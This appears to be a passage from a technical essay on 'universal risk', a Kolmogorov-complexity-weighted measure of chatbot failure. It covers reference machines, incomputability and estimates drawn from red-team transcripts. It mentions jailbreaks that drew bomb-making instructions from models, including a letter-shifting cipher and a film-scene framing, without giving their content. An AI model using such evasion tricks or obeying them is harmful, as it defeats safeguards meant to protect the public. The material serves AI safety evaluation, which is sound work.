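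The calculation so far ignores the fixed constants in the theorems, which matter at this scale. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* gives the factor as 2^K(P), with no further constant, for the probability that the machine's output begins with x, a close relative of m(x). But the Universal Risk Function uses 2^(−K(x)), and replacing m(x) with 2^(−K(x)) requires the coding theorem, which adds its own constant. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, describes the constant in the proof as "much larger than, say, 100 bits", because it includes the length of a complicated decoder. With 100 extra bits, the limit for all four models would be above 1 even for a population that took no bits to describe. A better proof might lower the constant, but we can't assume it is negligible.

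### Describing real users

K(P) is the length of a program, so the phrase "English speakers who want help with their work" doesn't count as a description of P unless the reference machine already contains detailed statistics on what such people type.

The language model UserLM-8b comes close. Naous, Laban and colleagues trained it to write like the human side of chatbot conversations (*Flipping the Dialogue*, 2025). Its parameters, about eight billion of them at 16 bits each, take up 128 billion bits, which would make the dominance constant 2^(128 billion). Much shorter programs may exist, but they would have to be billions of times shorter to fit within 43 bits.

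However, 2^K(P) may greatly exaggerate the constant. The guarantee needs only some c for which P(x) ≤ c · 2^(−K(x)) for every x, and the smallest such c is the largest value of P(x)/2^(−K(x)). In bits,

log c = the largest value of K(x) − log(1/P(x))

The constant therefore depends on the single input whose complexity is highest relative to its popularity. A population with many popular phrases may take millions of bits to describe even if no single phrase raises log c above 100.

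Real chat logs contain inputs that push it much higher. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found that 200,698 conversations in WildChat-4.8M, a larger version of the WildChat collection, begin with the same 500 characters, which tell the model to play an AI named Zexy in a gaming group chat. These conversations make up 6.27% of the total. Another 4.55% begin with instructions to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. In all, 774 such templates account for 39% of the collection.

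The first template gives a lower limit on c, though Hicke and Tomlinson don't connect the templates with simplicity weights. At 1.8 bits per character, the rate assumed earlier for English, its 500 characters have a complexity of 900 bits. Any program that prints a message beginning with the template will print only the template if we add an instruction, about 15 bits long, to stop after 500 characters. All the messages that begin with the template therefore have a combined simplicity weight of at most about 2^(−885). Their actual share of the conversations is 6.27%, or about 2^(−4), so c must be at least about 2^881. If the text carried only half a bit per character, c would still have to be over 2^230. With either value of c, the guarantee is useless for all four models in the table.

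Most of these templates probably come from software that sends requests automatically. Nine of the ten most common appear in bursts after September 2024, so a single script may be able to raise a population's constant by hundreds of bits within days. Ordinary use also changes, though less abruptly, so a constant calculated for last year's users may not hold for this year's. Between April and September 2024, the share of simple factual questions among tasks on Microsoft's Bing Copilot fell from 62% to 49%. Hicke and Tomlinson attribute such shifts mainly to new users, because individual users hardly changed their habits.

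### Changing the reference machine

If a developer reports universal risk as a score without the constant, the choice of reference machine can give that score almost any value.

The same problem affects simplicity priors over the goals an AI agent might learn. Suppose training selects a goal at random from those that fit the training data, favoring simpler goals. If even one catastrophic goal fits the data, some reference machine has such short programs for it that catastrophe is almost certain. Another machine has equally short programs for a harmless goal, which makes catastrophe very unlikely.

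For failing inputs, the construction works as follows. Take a universal machine U, an input x and a number k. On a new machine, let the programs 0, 10, 110 and so on, up to k − 1 ones followed by a zero, all print x. If a program begins with k ones, the new machine runs the rest of it on U. The new machine is universal, because it can do everything U can at a cost of k extra bits. Coin flips produce one of the short programs for x with probability 1 − 2^(−k). If R is the universal risk on U, with m(x) as the weights, then the universal risk on the new machine is

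R′ = (1 − 2^(−k)) · h(x) + 2^(−k) · R

With k = 10, choosing a failure with a harm score of 1 as x raises universal risk above 0.999. Choosing a harmless greeting divides it by 1,024. The model's behaviour is the same in both cases. (If the weights are 2^(−K(x)), no input can have a weight above one half, so this trick can raise the risk only to about 0.5.)

The input can be arbitrarily complex. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller gives the example of a string of a million coin flips. Its probability rises from about 2^(−1,000,000) to more than one half on a machine that has a one-bit program for it.

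In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove similar results about a proposed measure of machine intelligence. An agent's score is its average reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. This is the same formula as universal risk, with environments in place of inputs and rewards in place of harm scores. In one example, a single environment has 99.9% of the weight, and the agent's first action there determines whether it gets the maximum reward forever or nothing. Every agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001. They also prove that, for some choice of machine, an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score.

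One possible remedy is to allow only machines that are easy to translate to and from a standard machine. The rigged machine above can simulate U with only k extra bits, but a program that simulates the rigged machine on U has to contain x, so a limit on the length of such programs would exclude a machine rigged with Müller's million-bit string. The limit would be less effective against a short phrase. The common phrase in the invented example has a complexity of 45 bits, whereas a translator between two ordinary programming languages takes thousands of bits. Any limit loose enough to allow both languages would also allow a machine rigged to favour the phrase. Leike and Hutter raise the more basic objection that someone still has to choose the standard machine.

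Müller tried to avoid that choice by averaging over all machines. After reading the first few bits of a program, a universal machine behaves like some other machine, so random bits produce a random walk from machine to machine. Unnatural machines are hard to simulate, so the walk should seldom reach them. If the walk spent a stable long-run share of its time at each machine, those shares could serve as natural weights.

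Stable shares do not exist for the full set of universal machines. Müller constructs an endless series of universal machines, each of which very probably turns into a slightly modified copy of itself. A walk that starts at the first machine has at least a 28% chance of following the series forever. Some restricted families of machines have stable shares, but the answer then depends on which family is chosen.

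Müller argues that every other attempt will fail too, because the names of the objects are arbitrary. A computable rule could pair up all possible inputs and swap their encodings, giving gibberish the short codes that familiar English phrases had. The same theorems would hold for complexity measured after the swap, so only knowledge about people gives a reason to prefer the original encoding.

Some universal machines don't support the guarantee. Vitányi describes one that accepts only programs written twice in a row. It can still run every program, but it doubles every complexity and so squares every simplicity weight, so no constant makes the weights dominate all computable populations. The invariance theorem excludes such machines by requiring the reference machine to be optimal, which means it can simulate any other with only a fixed number of extra bits.

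### A language model as the reference machine

One could object that nobody would use a rigged machine to assess a chatbot. LLaMA-2, which Burden and colleagues use in place of a person, was trained on human text, so it gives a common English phrase a high probability and random characters a very low one. If such a model is the reference machine, the constant no longer depends on the length of a program for the population.

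Let Q(x) be the probability that the language model assigns to input x. If Q gives every input a positive probability, then

Σ P(x) · h(x) = Σ [P(x)/Q(x)] · Q(x) · h(x) ≤ c · Σ Q(x) · h(x)

where c is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x), the ratio of an input's real frequency to its modelled frequency. No smaller constant would work for every possible pattern of failures, since a chatbot might fail only on the input with the largest ratio.

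We can estimate a lower limit on this constant. The average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over real inputs can't exceed its maximum, so log c is at least that average. P is unknown, but no model can predict users' messages better on average than P does. If some model assigns those messages a higher average log-probability than Q does, the difference is therefore a low estimate of the average.

Naous and colleagues published suitable figures, though for a different purpose. They measured perplexity on user messages from WildChat conversations they had kept out of training. Perplexity is low when a model predicts text well, and its base-2 logarithm is the average number of bits needed to encode each token using the model.

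| Model | Perplexity | Bits per token | Excess over UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b-Base | 98.29 | 6.6 | 4.1 |
| Llama3-8b-Instruct | 26.19 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| UserLM-8b | 5.60 | 2.5 | 0 |

The figure for the base model may be misleading, because a base model with only one billion parameters did much better, at 37.68. The way the test presented the text may have put the larger model at a disadvantage. Llama3-8b-Instruct is a fairer choice for Q, since it was prompted to imitate a user.

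With Llama3-8b-Instruct as the reference machine, the ratio of real to modelled frequency grows by an average factor of at least 4.7 per token. After about 20 tokens, or 15 words, it reaches 2^43, which cancels a universal risk of 2^(−43). Real messages are much longer, and *Controllable User Simulation (2026)* reports that WildChat users average 113 words per message and 4.31 messages per conversation. At four tokens for every three words, log c is at least about 340 bits for an average message and 1,450 bits for an average conversation.

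Repeated templates probably explain little of this gap, because Naous and colleagues removed near-duplicate conversations first. A constant of 2^340 is far smaller than 2^(128 billion), but still far too large for the guarantee to be informative.

Dropping the inputs with the largest ratios would help only if they were rare. Suppose inputs with a ratio above c make up a fraction δ of the traffic. Their harm scores are at most 1, so expected risk is at most c · Σ Q(x) · h(x) + δ. With a universal risk of 2^(−43), this bound is useful only if c is well below 2^43. A typical message reaches that ratio after about 15 words, so δ would be a large fraction of ordinary traffic.

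These figures are only lower limits, and a sample of conversations can't provide an upper one. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) used one language model to define an artificial language, so they knew the true probability of each sequence. They trained other models on a million sequences from that language and tested them on 500,000 new ones. The trained models consistently gave the new sequences too little probability, and the error was larger for rarer sequences. More training data reduced the error without eliminating it. If language models underestimate the probability of users' messages in the same way, the largest ratios belong to inputs too rare to appear in a sample.

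A better reference machine would reduce the constant, but improving it takes data about users. UserLM-8b predicts users' messages well because it was trained on 343,951 real conversations. Its advantage also depends partly on who the users are, since its lead over Llama3-8b-Instruct shrank from 2.2 bits per token to 1.4 on PRISM, a separate collection of conversations. A model that predicted a population perfectly would have a constant of 1, and its weights would match measured usage. The guarantee is therefore informative only to the extent that the reference machine contains an estimate of user behaviour, which simplicity weights were meant to make unnecessary.

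### Comparing two models on one machine

We can tell which of two models has the lower limit without knowing the constant c, provided they face the same population. The same c then multiplies both of their universal risks, so it doesn't affect the ratio between their limits. The model with the lower limit may still do more harm in actual use.

The models' order can also change with the reference machine. Suppose model A fails only on the cipher from Burden and colleagues, and model B fails only on their plain request for a bomb, each with a harm score of 1. Treating all the published complexity estimates as bits gives the following universal risks.

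| Source of the complexity estimates | Model A (cipher) | Model B (plain request) | Riskier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| zlib | 2^(−128) | 2^(−408) | A, by a factor of 2^280 |
| GPT-2 | 2^(−108) | 2^(−103) | B, by a factor of 32 |
| GPT-3 (davinci) | 2^(−115) | 2^(−100) | B, by a factor of about 33,000 |
| LLaMA-2 | 2^(−134) | 2^(−115) | B, by a factor of about 520,000 |

The compressor zlib has no built-in information about English, so its complexity estimate is far higher for the longer request, whereas the language models predict ordinary English well.

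The formula for the rigged machine shows exactly when such a reversal is possible. Applying it to both models and subtracting gives

R′(A) − R′(B) = (1 − 2^(−k)) · [h_A(x) − h_B(x)] + 2^(−k) · [R(A) − R(B)]

As k grows, the first term determines which model looks riskier. If A is worse than B on any input, choosing that input as x makes A look riskier on some machine. The two models therefore rank the same way on every machine only if one is at least as safe as the other on every input. An update that fixes some failures and causes no new ones meets this condition, but two separately trained models almost certainly don't.

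A large gap offers some protection against less extreme changes of machine. If two machines can simulate each other with programs of b₁ and b₂ bits, switching between them changes the ratio of two models' universal risks by a factor of at most 2^(b₁+b₂). The widest gap among the four models in the transcripts is 30 bits, between the plain model and the one with rejection sampling. Their order is therefore guaranteed only if the two simulation programs total less than 30 bits, or about four and a half keyboard characters, and the programs for any pair of ordinary programming languages would be far longer.

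Developers can at least name the machine before they test, so that they can't pick a convenient one afterward, and they can repeat the comparison on several others. GPT-2, GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 all rank model B as riskier, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all three learned mostly from English text, where plain requests are common and ciphers are rare.

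## What can and cannot be computed

The complexities used in the universal-risk figures so far are all estimated or made up, because no program can calculate K(x) for every x. Burden and colleagues acknowledge that their measures have this problem. A developer can always look for evidence that universal risk is higher than it seems, but the problem makes it much harder to get evidence that the risk is low, and sometimes impossible to prove it.

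### Why no program computes K

The proof is a version of the Berry paradox, which concerns "the smallest natural number which cannot be defined by twelve English words". That phrase defines the number in twelve English words. Shen turns the paradox into a proof by replacing English phrases with programs.

No program can calculate K(x) for every string x. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above 10,000 bits. Suppose the calculator and the search together take 2,000 bits, and the number 10,000 takes about 22 more. Then a program of about 2,022 bits would print a string that no program of 10,000 bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. If the calculator were longer, the same argument would work with a larger number in place of 10,000, because the bits needed to write a number grow much more slowly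 than the number itself.

Shen also shows that if a program's answers never exceed the true complexity, they all stay below some fixed number. Lower bounds on complexity therefore run out, while any program that prints x gives an upper bound. Vitányi proves that no program can give the correct complexity for infinitely many strings, even if it may decline to answer for the others. (Both use the version of complexity without the prefix-free condition, but the same arguments work for K.)

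Kolmogorov complexity is computable on any finite set of strings, because a program can contain a table of their complexities. A language model accepts only finitely many inputs, so such a table exists in principle. No general method can fill it in, however, because a shorter program that has been running for years may still halt and output the input.

### Approaching universal risk from below

Algorithmic probability is easier to approximate. As in the proof of the coding theorem, a computer can run all programs in parallel by running the first t programs for t steps each in stage t. Every halting program eventually gets enough steps to finish, so the total weight of the programs found to output x rises towards m(x) and never exceeds it.

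The same process works for universal risk if the model and judge are computable. Each time a new program p halts and prints an input x, the computer runs the model and judge on x and adds 2^(−|p|) · h(x) to a running total. This total, R_t, rises towards the universal risk R. If the weights are 2^(−K(x)), only the shortest program found so far for each input counts. R_t may still rise after any amount of searching, because a program that has run for a trillion steps may halt on the next one and print an input that triggers a failure.

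The search also gives an upper limit on R, but a poor one. All the programs together have a weight of at most 1, so failures can have at most 1 minus the weight of the programs found to print harmless inputs. But programs that never halt have some of the weight, and the search can't tell them apart from programs that will halt later. The upper limit therefore never falls below R plus the probability that the machine runs forever. If that probability were 10%, the limit would stay above 0.1, about a hundred billion times the universal risk in the invented example with three failures. Proving that particular programs never halt would lower the limit, but no method can do this for every such program.

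No program can compute R to arbitrary precision when the weights are m(x) and the model has a total failure, an input x with a harm score of 1. For every program p, a companion program that is c bits longer, where c is fixed, runs p and then prints x. If p halts, the companion adds 2^(−|p|−c) to R. A program that could compute R to arbitrary precision could run the search until less than 2^(−n−c) was missing from the total. Any program of up to n bits whose companion was still running would then never halt. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

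*Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* (Barmpalias, 2017) surveys stronger results about Omega, the probability that a universal machine halts when coin flips supply its program. If a program can list the members of a non-empty set, the probability that the machine prints one of them is algorithmically random, meaning that no program can compress its binary digits by more than a fixed amount. When every harm score is 0 or 1, universal risk is the probability of printing a failure, so it is algorithmically random even for a model with a single failure.

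More computing time helps little. According to Barmpalias, running 2^t stages of the search instead of t, or using any other computable speed-up, reduces the remaining error in Omega by at most a fixed factor, which is the same for every t. The same holds for universal risk with scores of 0 and 1, because approximations to any two such numbers converge at proportional rates.

### A limit on what anyone can prove

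Chaitin's incompleteness theorem limits when a developer could replace the search with a mathematical proof that R is below 2^(−L) for some large L. Chaitin (1974) studied the limits of formal proof by counting the bits in a theory's axioms. Neither he nor Burden and colleagues apply the theorem to risk.

If x is a total failure, the earlier bound for individual inputs becomes, under either weighting,

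2^(−K(x)) ≤ R

A proof that R < 2^(−L) would therefore prove that K(x) > L. If the harm score of x were only 0.5, the proof would show that K(x) > L − 1.

Chaitin's theorem says that every suitable formal theory has a number L₀ such that, for any L ≥ L₀, the theory can't prove "K(x) > L" for any particular string x. The proof uses the Berry paradox again. A program lists the theory's theorems until it finds one of the form "K(x) > L", and then prints x. The program contains a description of the theory, the number L and some fixed instructions. If L is greater than the program's total length, printing x would show that the theorem is false, so a suitable theory can't prove it. In *The Berry Paradox*, Chaitin recalls telephoning Gödel in 1974 about a proof based on this paradox.

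So the theory can't certify a universal risk below 2^(−L₀) for any model with a total failure, even when the risk is that low. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* gives the example of a theory with a limit of 5,000 bits. The vast majority of 6,000-bit strings have a complexity above 5,000, but the theory can't prove this for any of them. If a model's only failure were one such string, its universal risk would almost certainly be far below 2^(−5,000), but the theory couldn't prove it.

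This limit applies even if the developer doesn't know about the failure, because a calculation within the theory can confirm that x is a total failure whether or not anyone has tried x. A valid certificate below 2^(−L₀) would therefore imply that the model has no total failures, which is a worst-case guarantee. Such certificates can exist. For example, a model that provably refuses every request has a universal risk of 0 if the judge always scores its refusals as 0.

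According to *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016), the argument requires a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose theorems a program can list. A consistent theory cannot prove a false claim that K(x) > L, because some program of length at most L would then output x, and the theory could prove that it does. To apply the argument to risk, the theory must also be able to derive the inequality above, and the model and judge must be programs whose results it can check. The weights must use exact complexity, with no time limit.

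### How large the limit is

The theorem's practical importance depends on L₀. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* puts it at roughly the complexity of the theory and suggests that this might be 5,000 bits for ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Shen roughly estimates that L₀ is at most 100,000 for most natural choices of theory and machine. Chaitin wrote the search program in Lisp. In one version of *The Limits of Mathematics*, a theory of complexity N can't prove that anything has a complexity above N + 994. The constant is 1,127 in an alternative version and 4,696 in a tutorial version, because the programming details differ.

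This barrier is high compared with the complexities of known failures, although Baez (2016) calls it "surprisingly low" in *Surprises in Logic*. In Burden and colleagues' transcripts, the simplest harmful conversations with the four models have estimated complexities between 43.7 and 73.5 bits. If those estimates are right and the conversations are total failures, no true certificate for these models could go below about 2^(−74). Chaitin's theorem doesn't rule out certificates in that range or the earlier target of 0.5 × 2^(−50).

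It does affect the guarantee for real users, which is informative only when L exceeds the logarithm of the dominance constant. If the developer uses 2^K(P) as the constant and describes the population with an eight-billion-parameter model such as UserLM-8b, L must exceed 128 billion, far above any of these estimates of L₀. Estimates of the constant from chat data, such as 1,450 bits for an average conversation, are below 5,000, but they are only lower limits on the true constant.

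A certificate that the theorem allows may still be too hard to produce. To prove that R is below 2^(−50), a developer would at least have to show that no program of up to 50 bits prints a total failure. There can be about 10^15 such programs, and some run forever. Vitányi reported in 2020 that researchers had determined the longest running times of halting Turing machines (a simple formal model of a computer) only for machines with fewer than five states.

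Adding axioms can raise L₀, but only by about the amount of information they contain. In *Forbidden Information*, Levin considers whether informal reasoning might avoid such limits, as Gödel believed. He proves that any extension of ordinary arithmetic that settles every statement of n bits must contain nearly all the information in the first n digits of numbers like Omega. He argues that it is impossible to create such information about a specific mathematical sequence.

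Changing the reference machine can move the limit much further. Suppose a machine has a one-bit program that searches for a ZFC proof that some string has complexity above 1 on that same machine, and then prints the string. If ZFC is consistent, no such proof exists, so ZFC can't prove that a model with a total failure has a universal risk below one half on this machine. Barmpalias describes a related construction by Robert Solovay, a version of Omega for which ZFC can't determine a single binary digit. Conversely, if a machine accepts only programs that begin with a million zeros, every model has a universal risk of at most 2^(−1,000,000), a bound that is easy to prove but gives no information about the model.

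### The cost of making the weights add up to 1

The values of m(x) add up to less than 1, so a developer who prefers ordinary probabilities could divide every weight by the total, Omega. This would not change the ratio between two models' universal risks, and it would preserve dominance because every weight would increase.

However, the new weights can't be approached from below. As the search continues, the estimates of m(x) and of the total both rise, so their ratio may move in either direction. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this for a close relative of m(x), the probability that a machine's output begins with x. The normalised version is only "limit computable", which means a program can produce guesses that converge to the right value, but nobody can tell how close the latest guess is. Another version, which ignores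 programs with finite output, is not even limit computable on some machines.

No program can approach from below a set of weights that add up to exactly 1 and dominate every computable distribution. If one could, subtracting its lower bounds on all the other weights from 1 would give an upper bound on each weight, so the weights would be computable. But computable weights can't dominate every computable distribution. Leike and Hutter show this for their prior by constructing a sequence in which each bit is the one the prior makes less likely, so the prior gives the first t bits a probability of at most 2^(−t). If the prior were computable, the sequence would be too, and so would the distribution that gives it probability 1. That distribution would exceed the prior by a factor of at least 2^t on the first t bits, so no constant factor would be enough for every t.

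Normalising therefore loses the best computational property of the weights and gains very little. If Omega were 0.9, normalising would raise every risk figure by 11%.

### Harm without an upper limit

Burden and colleagues' formula multiplies each weight by Harm(C) and sets no upper limit on harm. If harm is measured in units such as dollars or deaths, the sum can be infinite.

Suppose harm is computable and has no upper limit. For each number k, a program can search for the first input with a harm of at least k². The program needs only about log k + 2 log log k bits to specify k, plus a fixed number for the search. The input's weight is therefore at least a constant times 1/(k log² k), the same lower bound that Grünwald and Vitányi give for a string of k zeros. Since its harm is at least k², the input contributes at least a constant times k/log² k to the sum. This is about 10 times the constant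 for k = 1,000 and about 2,500 times for k = 1,000,000. The contributions grow without limit, so the sum is infinite. Any two models with this property have infinite risk, so the developer can't use it to compare them.

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves that if an agent considers every computable environment possible and has a computable utility function, its expected utility converges if and only if that function is bounded. The proof constructs environments whose utility grows faster than any computable function, and so faster than their probabilities can shrink.

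*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to repeated interactions, which are closer to conversations. For a computable utility function with no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If the function has no lower limit either, the expected utility is always undefined. De Blanc suggests several remedies, such as considering fewer environments, and describes a bounded utility function as perhaps the simplest.

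Because harm is scored from 0 to 1, universal risk can't exceed the sum of the weights, which is at most 1. Limiting input length instead would also keep the risk finite, but the most extreme harms could still dominate it. However, a bounded scale requires someone to decide what counts as the worst harm. On a proportional scale where a disaster with a million deaths scores 1, a single death scores one-millionth. If a single death also scores 1, the scores no longer show that the disaster is worse.

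### What a time limit makes computable

One way to address all these difficulties is to count only programs that finish within t steps. Shen uses such a limit to show that complexity can be approximated from above, because the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps is computable and falls to the true complexity as t increases. With a time limit, universal risk for a fixed set of inputs is also computable, so Chaitin's theorem no longer prevents a proof that it is low.

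The time limit weakens the guarantee because, as with the time-bounded distributions discussed earlier, the weights no longer dominate every computable population. Inputs whose short descriptions take too long to run get too little weight, so the time-bounded figure can fall below universal risk on the same machine but never exceed it. Vitányi shows that every time limit leads to overestimates of complexity for infinitely many strings. Grünwald and Vitányi add that resource-limited versions of complexity lack some of the original's elegant properties.

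Even a computable quantity can take too long to compute in practice. A machine can read up to t bits of its program in t steps, so even a limit of 1,000 steps allows as many as 2^1,000 different programs. Testing the model on the output of randomly drawn programs, as described earlier, takes less computation, but by the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 2^(−50) would take about 3.4 × 10^15 draws without a failure. Anyone who wants a figure for an actual model therefore has to replace the search for programs with something faster, such as a file compressor or a language model.

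## Estimating the weights in practice

Every practical substitute for K(x) uses a short description of the input, which may not be the shortest. On a reference machine with the decoder built in, the length of this description can be far above K(x) but at most a few bits below it. Each extra bit halves an input's weight, so overstating every complexity by ten bits understates universal risk by a factor of about a thousand.

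### File compressors

A compressor such as zlib replaces repeated passages with references to earlier copies and gives common characters short codes. The compressed file and the decompressor together form a program that prints the original text. For a user's turn u that follows a conversation h, Burden and colleagues suggest compressing the conversation with and without the turn and taking the difference:

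complexity of u given h ≈ |Z(hu)| − |Z(h)|

Here |Z(…)| is the compressed length in bits. If the conversation so far compresses to 4,000 bits and adding the turn raises this to 4,150, the turn's complexity is about 150 bits. A turn that mostly repeats the model's last reply adds very few bits.

Vitányi considers it reasonable to estimate the complexity of natural data with compressors, assuming that such data mainly contain regularities a good compressor can find. The assumption fails for the digits of π, because a short program prints them but a compressor finds no pattern in them. Even for natural data, nobody can tell how far an estimate lies above the true complexity. Vitányi cites an analysis showing that if the data come from a restricted class of sources, the probability of an error above k bits falls exponentially with k. But that analysis doesn't supply concrete classes to use.

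Most prompts are too short for a compressor to work well. A compressor starts each file with no information about the language, and a short prompt contains few repetitions. In *The Kolmogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), gzip reduced 16-byte pieces of audio data to 97% of their original size, 128-byte pieces to 62%, and a megabyte to 40%.

### Language-model probabilities

A language model already has that knowledge. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. To estimate the complexity of a turn u with tokens t₁, …, tₙ, Burden and colleagues add up the negative logarithms of its tokens' probabilities:

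complexity of u given h ≈ −[log p(t₁ | h) + log p(t₂ | h, t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | h, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)]

Three tokens with probabilities of 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4 take 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 bits to encode. The conversational complexity is the sum of these estimates over the user's turns.

Arithmetic coding uses these probabilities to compress a text. It gives every possible text an interval between 0 and 1 whose length equals the text's probability, then stores a binary fraction that identifies the interval. Pass (2026) proves in *The Value of a Prompt* that the fraction is less than two bits longer than the negative logarithm of the probability. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that this length bounds K only up to a constant, which covers the language model, its tokenizer, the formatting rules and the coder. LLaMA-2's seven billion parameters alone take up 112 billion bits, at 16 bits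 each, so the constant is small only if the reference machine has LLaMA-2 built in.

Even on such a machine, the estimate can be far too high, because some patterns are easy to describe but hard to predict one token at a time. Suppose a user types the plain request for a bomb with every letter moved 13 places along the alphabet. If LLaMA-2 needs 5 bits for each garbled character, the 63 characters take 315 bits. A program could store the original request in 115 bits and use perhaps 30 more for the instruction to shift the letters. The language model's estimate would then understate this input's weight by a factor of 2^170, or about 10^51.

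Burden and colleagues compare the methods on their three conversations that end in bomb-making instructions. All figures are in bits.

| Method | Film scene | Cipher | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 2,224 | 128 | 504 |
| zlib | 1,480 | 128 | 408 |
| GPT-2 | 354 | 108 | 103 |
| GPT-3 (davinci) | 313 | 115 | 100 |
| LLaMA-2 (7B) | 352 | 134 | 115 |

The compressor zlib shortens the film scene by a third and the plain request by a fifth, but doesn't shorten the cipher. The language models shorten both English texts by more than three quarters. Zlib's compressed length for the plain request is 293 bits longer than LLaMA-2's, so the request's weight is about 10^88 times smaller under zlib.

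Each extra bit halves the weight, so even small differences between the three language models' estimates become large differences in weight. Their estimates for the plain request range from 100 to 115 bits, a factor of about 33,000 in weight. For the film scene, the highest and lowest estimates differ by 41 bits, a factor of about two trillion.

LLaMA-2's figure for the cipher is also six bits higher than the number needed to store the text uncompressed. A developer can avoid such cases by running several methods and keeping the lowest figure. Recording which of four methods was used adds two bits.

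Small numerical errors also matter, because each additional bit halves the weight. Burden and colleagues found that the log-probabilities their software reported for a token changed slightly when more text followed it. In long conversations, these differences accumulated until the results were invalid, and the team had to change its procedure. An error of 0.05 bits per token can add up to 10 bits over 200 tokens, which changes the weight by a factor of about a thousand. Confusing units can cause a larger error. Many interfaces report natural logarithms, which developers have to multiply by 1.44 to get bits. A developer who forgot to do this would record a 63-bit input as 43.7 bits and give it about 650,000 times too much weight.

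Estimating each turn separately also shows where in a conversation the user supplied most of the information. In Kevin Roose's conversation with Bing, the estimate was low for simple questions, such as what the chatbot's internal code name was. It rose sharply when Roose introduced the idea of a "shadow self" and when he asked the chatbot to imagine destructive acts.

But complexity measured this way mostly reflects length. In a sample of 5,000 red-team conversations, Burden and colleagues found a correlation of 0.949 between the two, so length accounts for about 90% of the variation in complexity. For most conversations, weighting by these estimates is therefore much like giving shorter ones more weight.

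### Small machines and generated programs

Hector Zenil and colleagues have tried to estimate algorithmic probability directly by running large numbers of small Turing machines and counting how often each output appears. They then use the coding theorem to take the negative logarithm of an output's frequency as the output's complexity.

Vitányi objects that the method ignores the constant in the coding theorem. The complexities it produces are below about 20 bits, while the constant in the known proof is well over 100, so the constant could account for the whole result. He also finds an error in one version, which gives the machine numbered i a weight proportional to 1/i. These weights can't be probabilities, because the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. He considers the method suggestive but says nobody can prove its results correct. The method is also far from handling prompts,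 because the strings in the experiments he discusses are at most five bits long, less than one keyboard character.

A longer search may find shorter programs, but it's hard to know when to stop. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) studies how the shortest known program for a string shrinks as the time limit rises. Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that the chance of another improvement falls exponentially with the time since the last one. Experiments on three simple universal systems, including a cellular automaton and a minimal programming language, supported this result, which gives a developer some reason to abandon a search that hasn't improved for a long time. But the result concerns strings drawn from an assumed distribution, and an attacker could choose an atypical string whose short program takes a very long time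 to run.

Vitányi also describes a theorem that a fast algorithm can take any string and produce a short list containing a program for it whose length is within a fixed number of bits of the shortest. This doesn't reveal the string's complexity, because the algorithm can't tell which program on the list is the right one, and some of the candidates may run forever.

A language model that writes code can search for programs more selectively. Yoran and colleagues give models a sequence of data and ask for the shortest program that prints it. If running the program reproduces the sequence, the program's length is an upper bound on the sequence's complexity. In one of their examples, a sequence of 74 numbers contains several runs that count upwards in steps of 3, 1 or 5. The sequence takes 592 bits uncompressed, and gzip makes it longer. Arithmetic coding with a language model reduces it to 416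 bits, and a program that describes the runs takes 320 bits.

The results on real text were much worse. For 128-byte pieces of Wikipedia, GPT-4o wrote a correct program 54% of the time, and its correct programs were on average 1.94 times as long as the text compressed with gzip. Llama-3.1-405B succeeded 6.5% of the time, with programs 3.17 times as long. In a sample of correct programs for natural data (text, audio and DNA), over 95% simply repeated the input. A model trained on artificial sequences got 92.5% of such sequences right and beat gzip on them, but it almost never succeeded on real data.

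Those models date from 2024, and newer ones probably do better. But ordinary English has few regularities that a short program can exploit. The main ones are vocabulary, spelling and grammar, and a program needs to contain a good part of a dictionary to use them. Code-writing models seem more useful for inputs like the repeated word or the shifted letters, where a few lines of code capture a pattern that a language model's probabilities don't reflect.

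### Estimates from red-team transcripts

Burden and colleagues used LLaMA-2 to analyse red-team transcripts from a collection of about 40,000 conversations with Anthropic's models. They counted the fifth of conversations with the lowest harmlessness scores as clearly harmful and the fifth with the highest scores as clearly harmless, and divided both groups by model type. In the table, the total weight is the sum of 2^(−complexity) over a model's harmful conversations.

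| Model | Simplest failure (bits) | Its weight | Total weight of failures | Share from simplest | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 43.7 | 7.01 × 10^(−14) | 11.5 × 10^(−14) | 61% | 1,401 | 361 |
| Context distillation | 52.5 | 1.58 × 10^(−16) | 6.80 × 10^(−16) | 23% | 6,211 | 1,385 |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 56.8 | 8.17 × 10^(−18) | 8.77 × 10^(−18) | 93% | 158 | 3,580 |
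| Rejection sampling | 73.5 | 7.28 × 10^(−23) | 10.5 × 10^(−23) | 69% | 22 | 2,467 |

The ranking is plausible, with the untrained model about a billion times as risky as the one with rejection sampling. But each figure depends largely on a single conversation. Without its simplest failure, the model trained with human feedback would have a total of 0.60 × 10^(−18), about a fifteenth of the reported value. If the tester had made that request slightly longer, the estimate would have been far lower.

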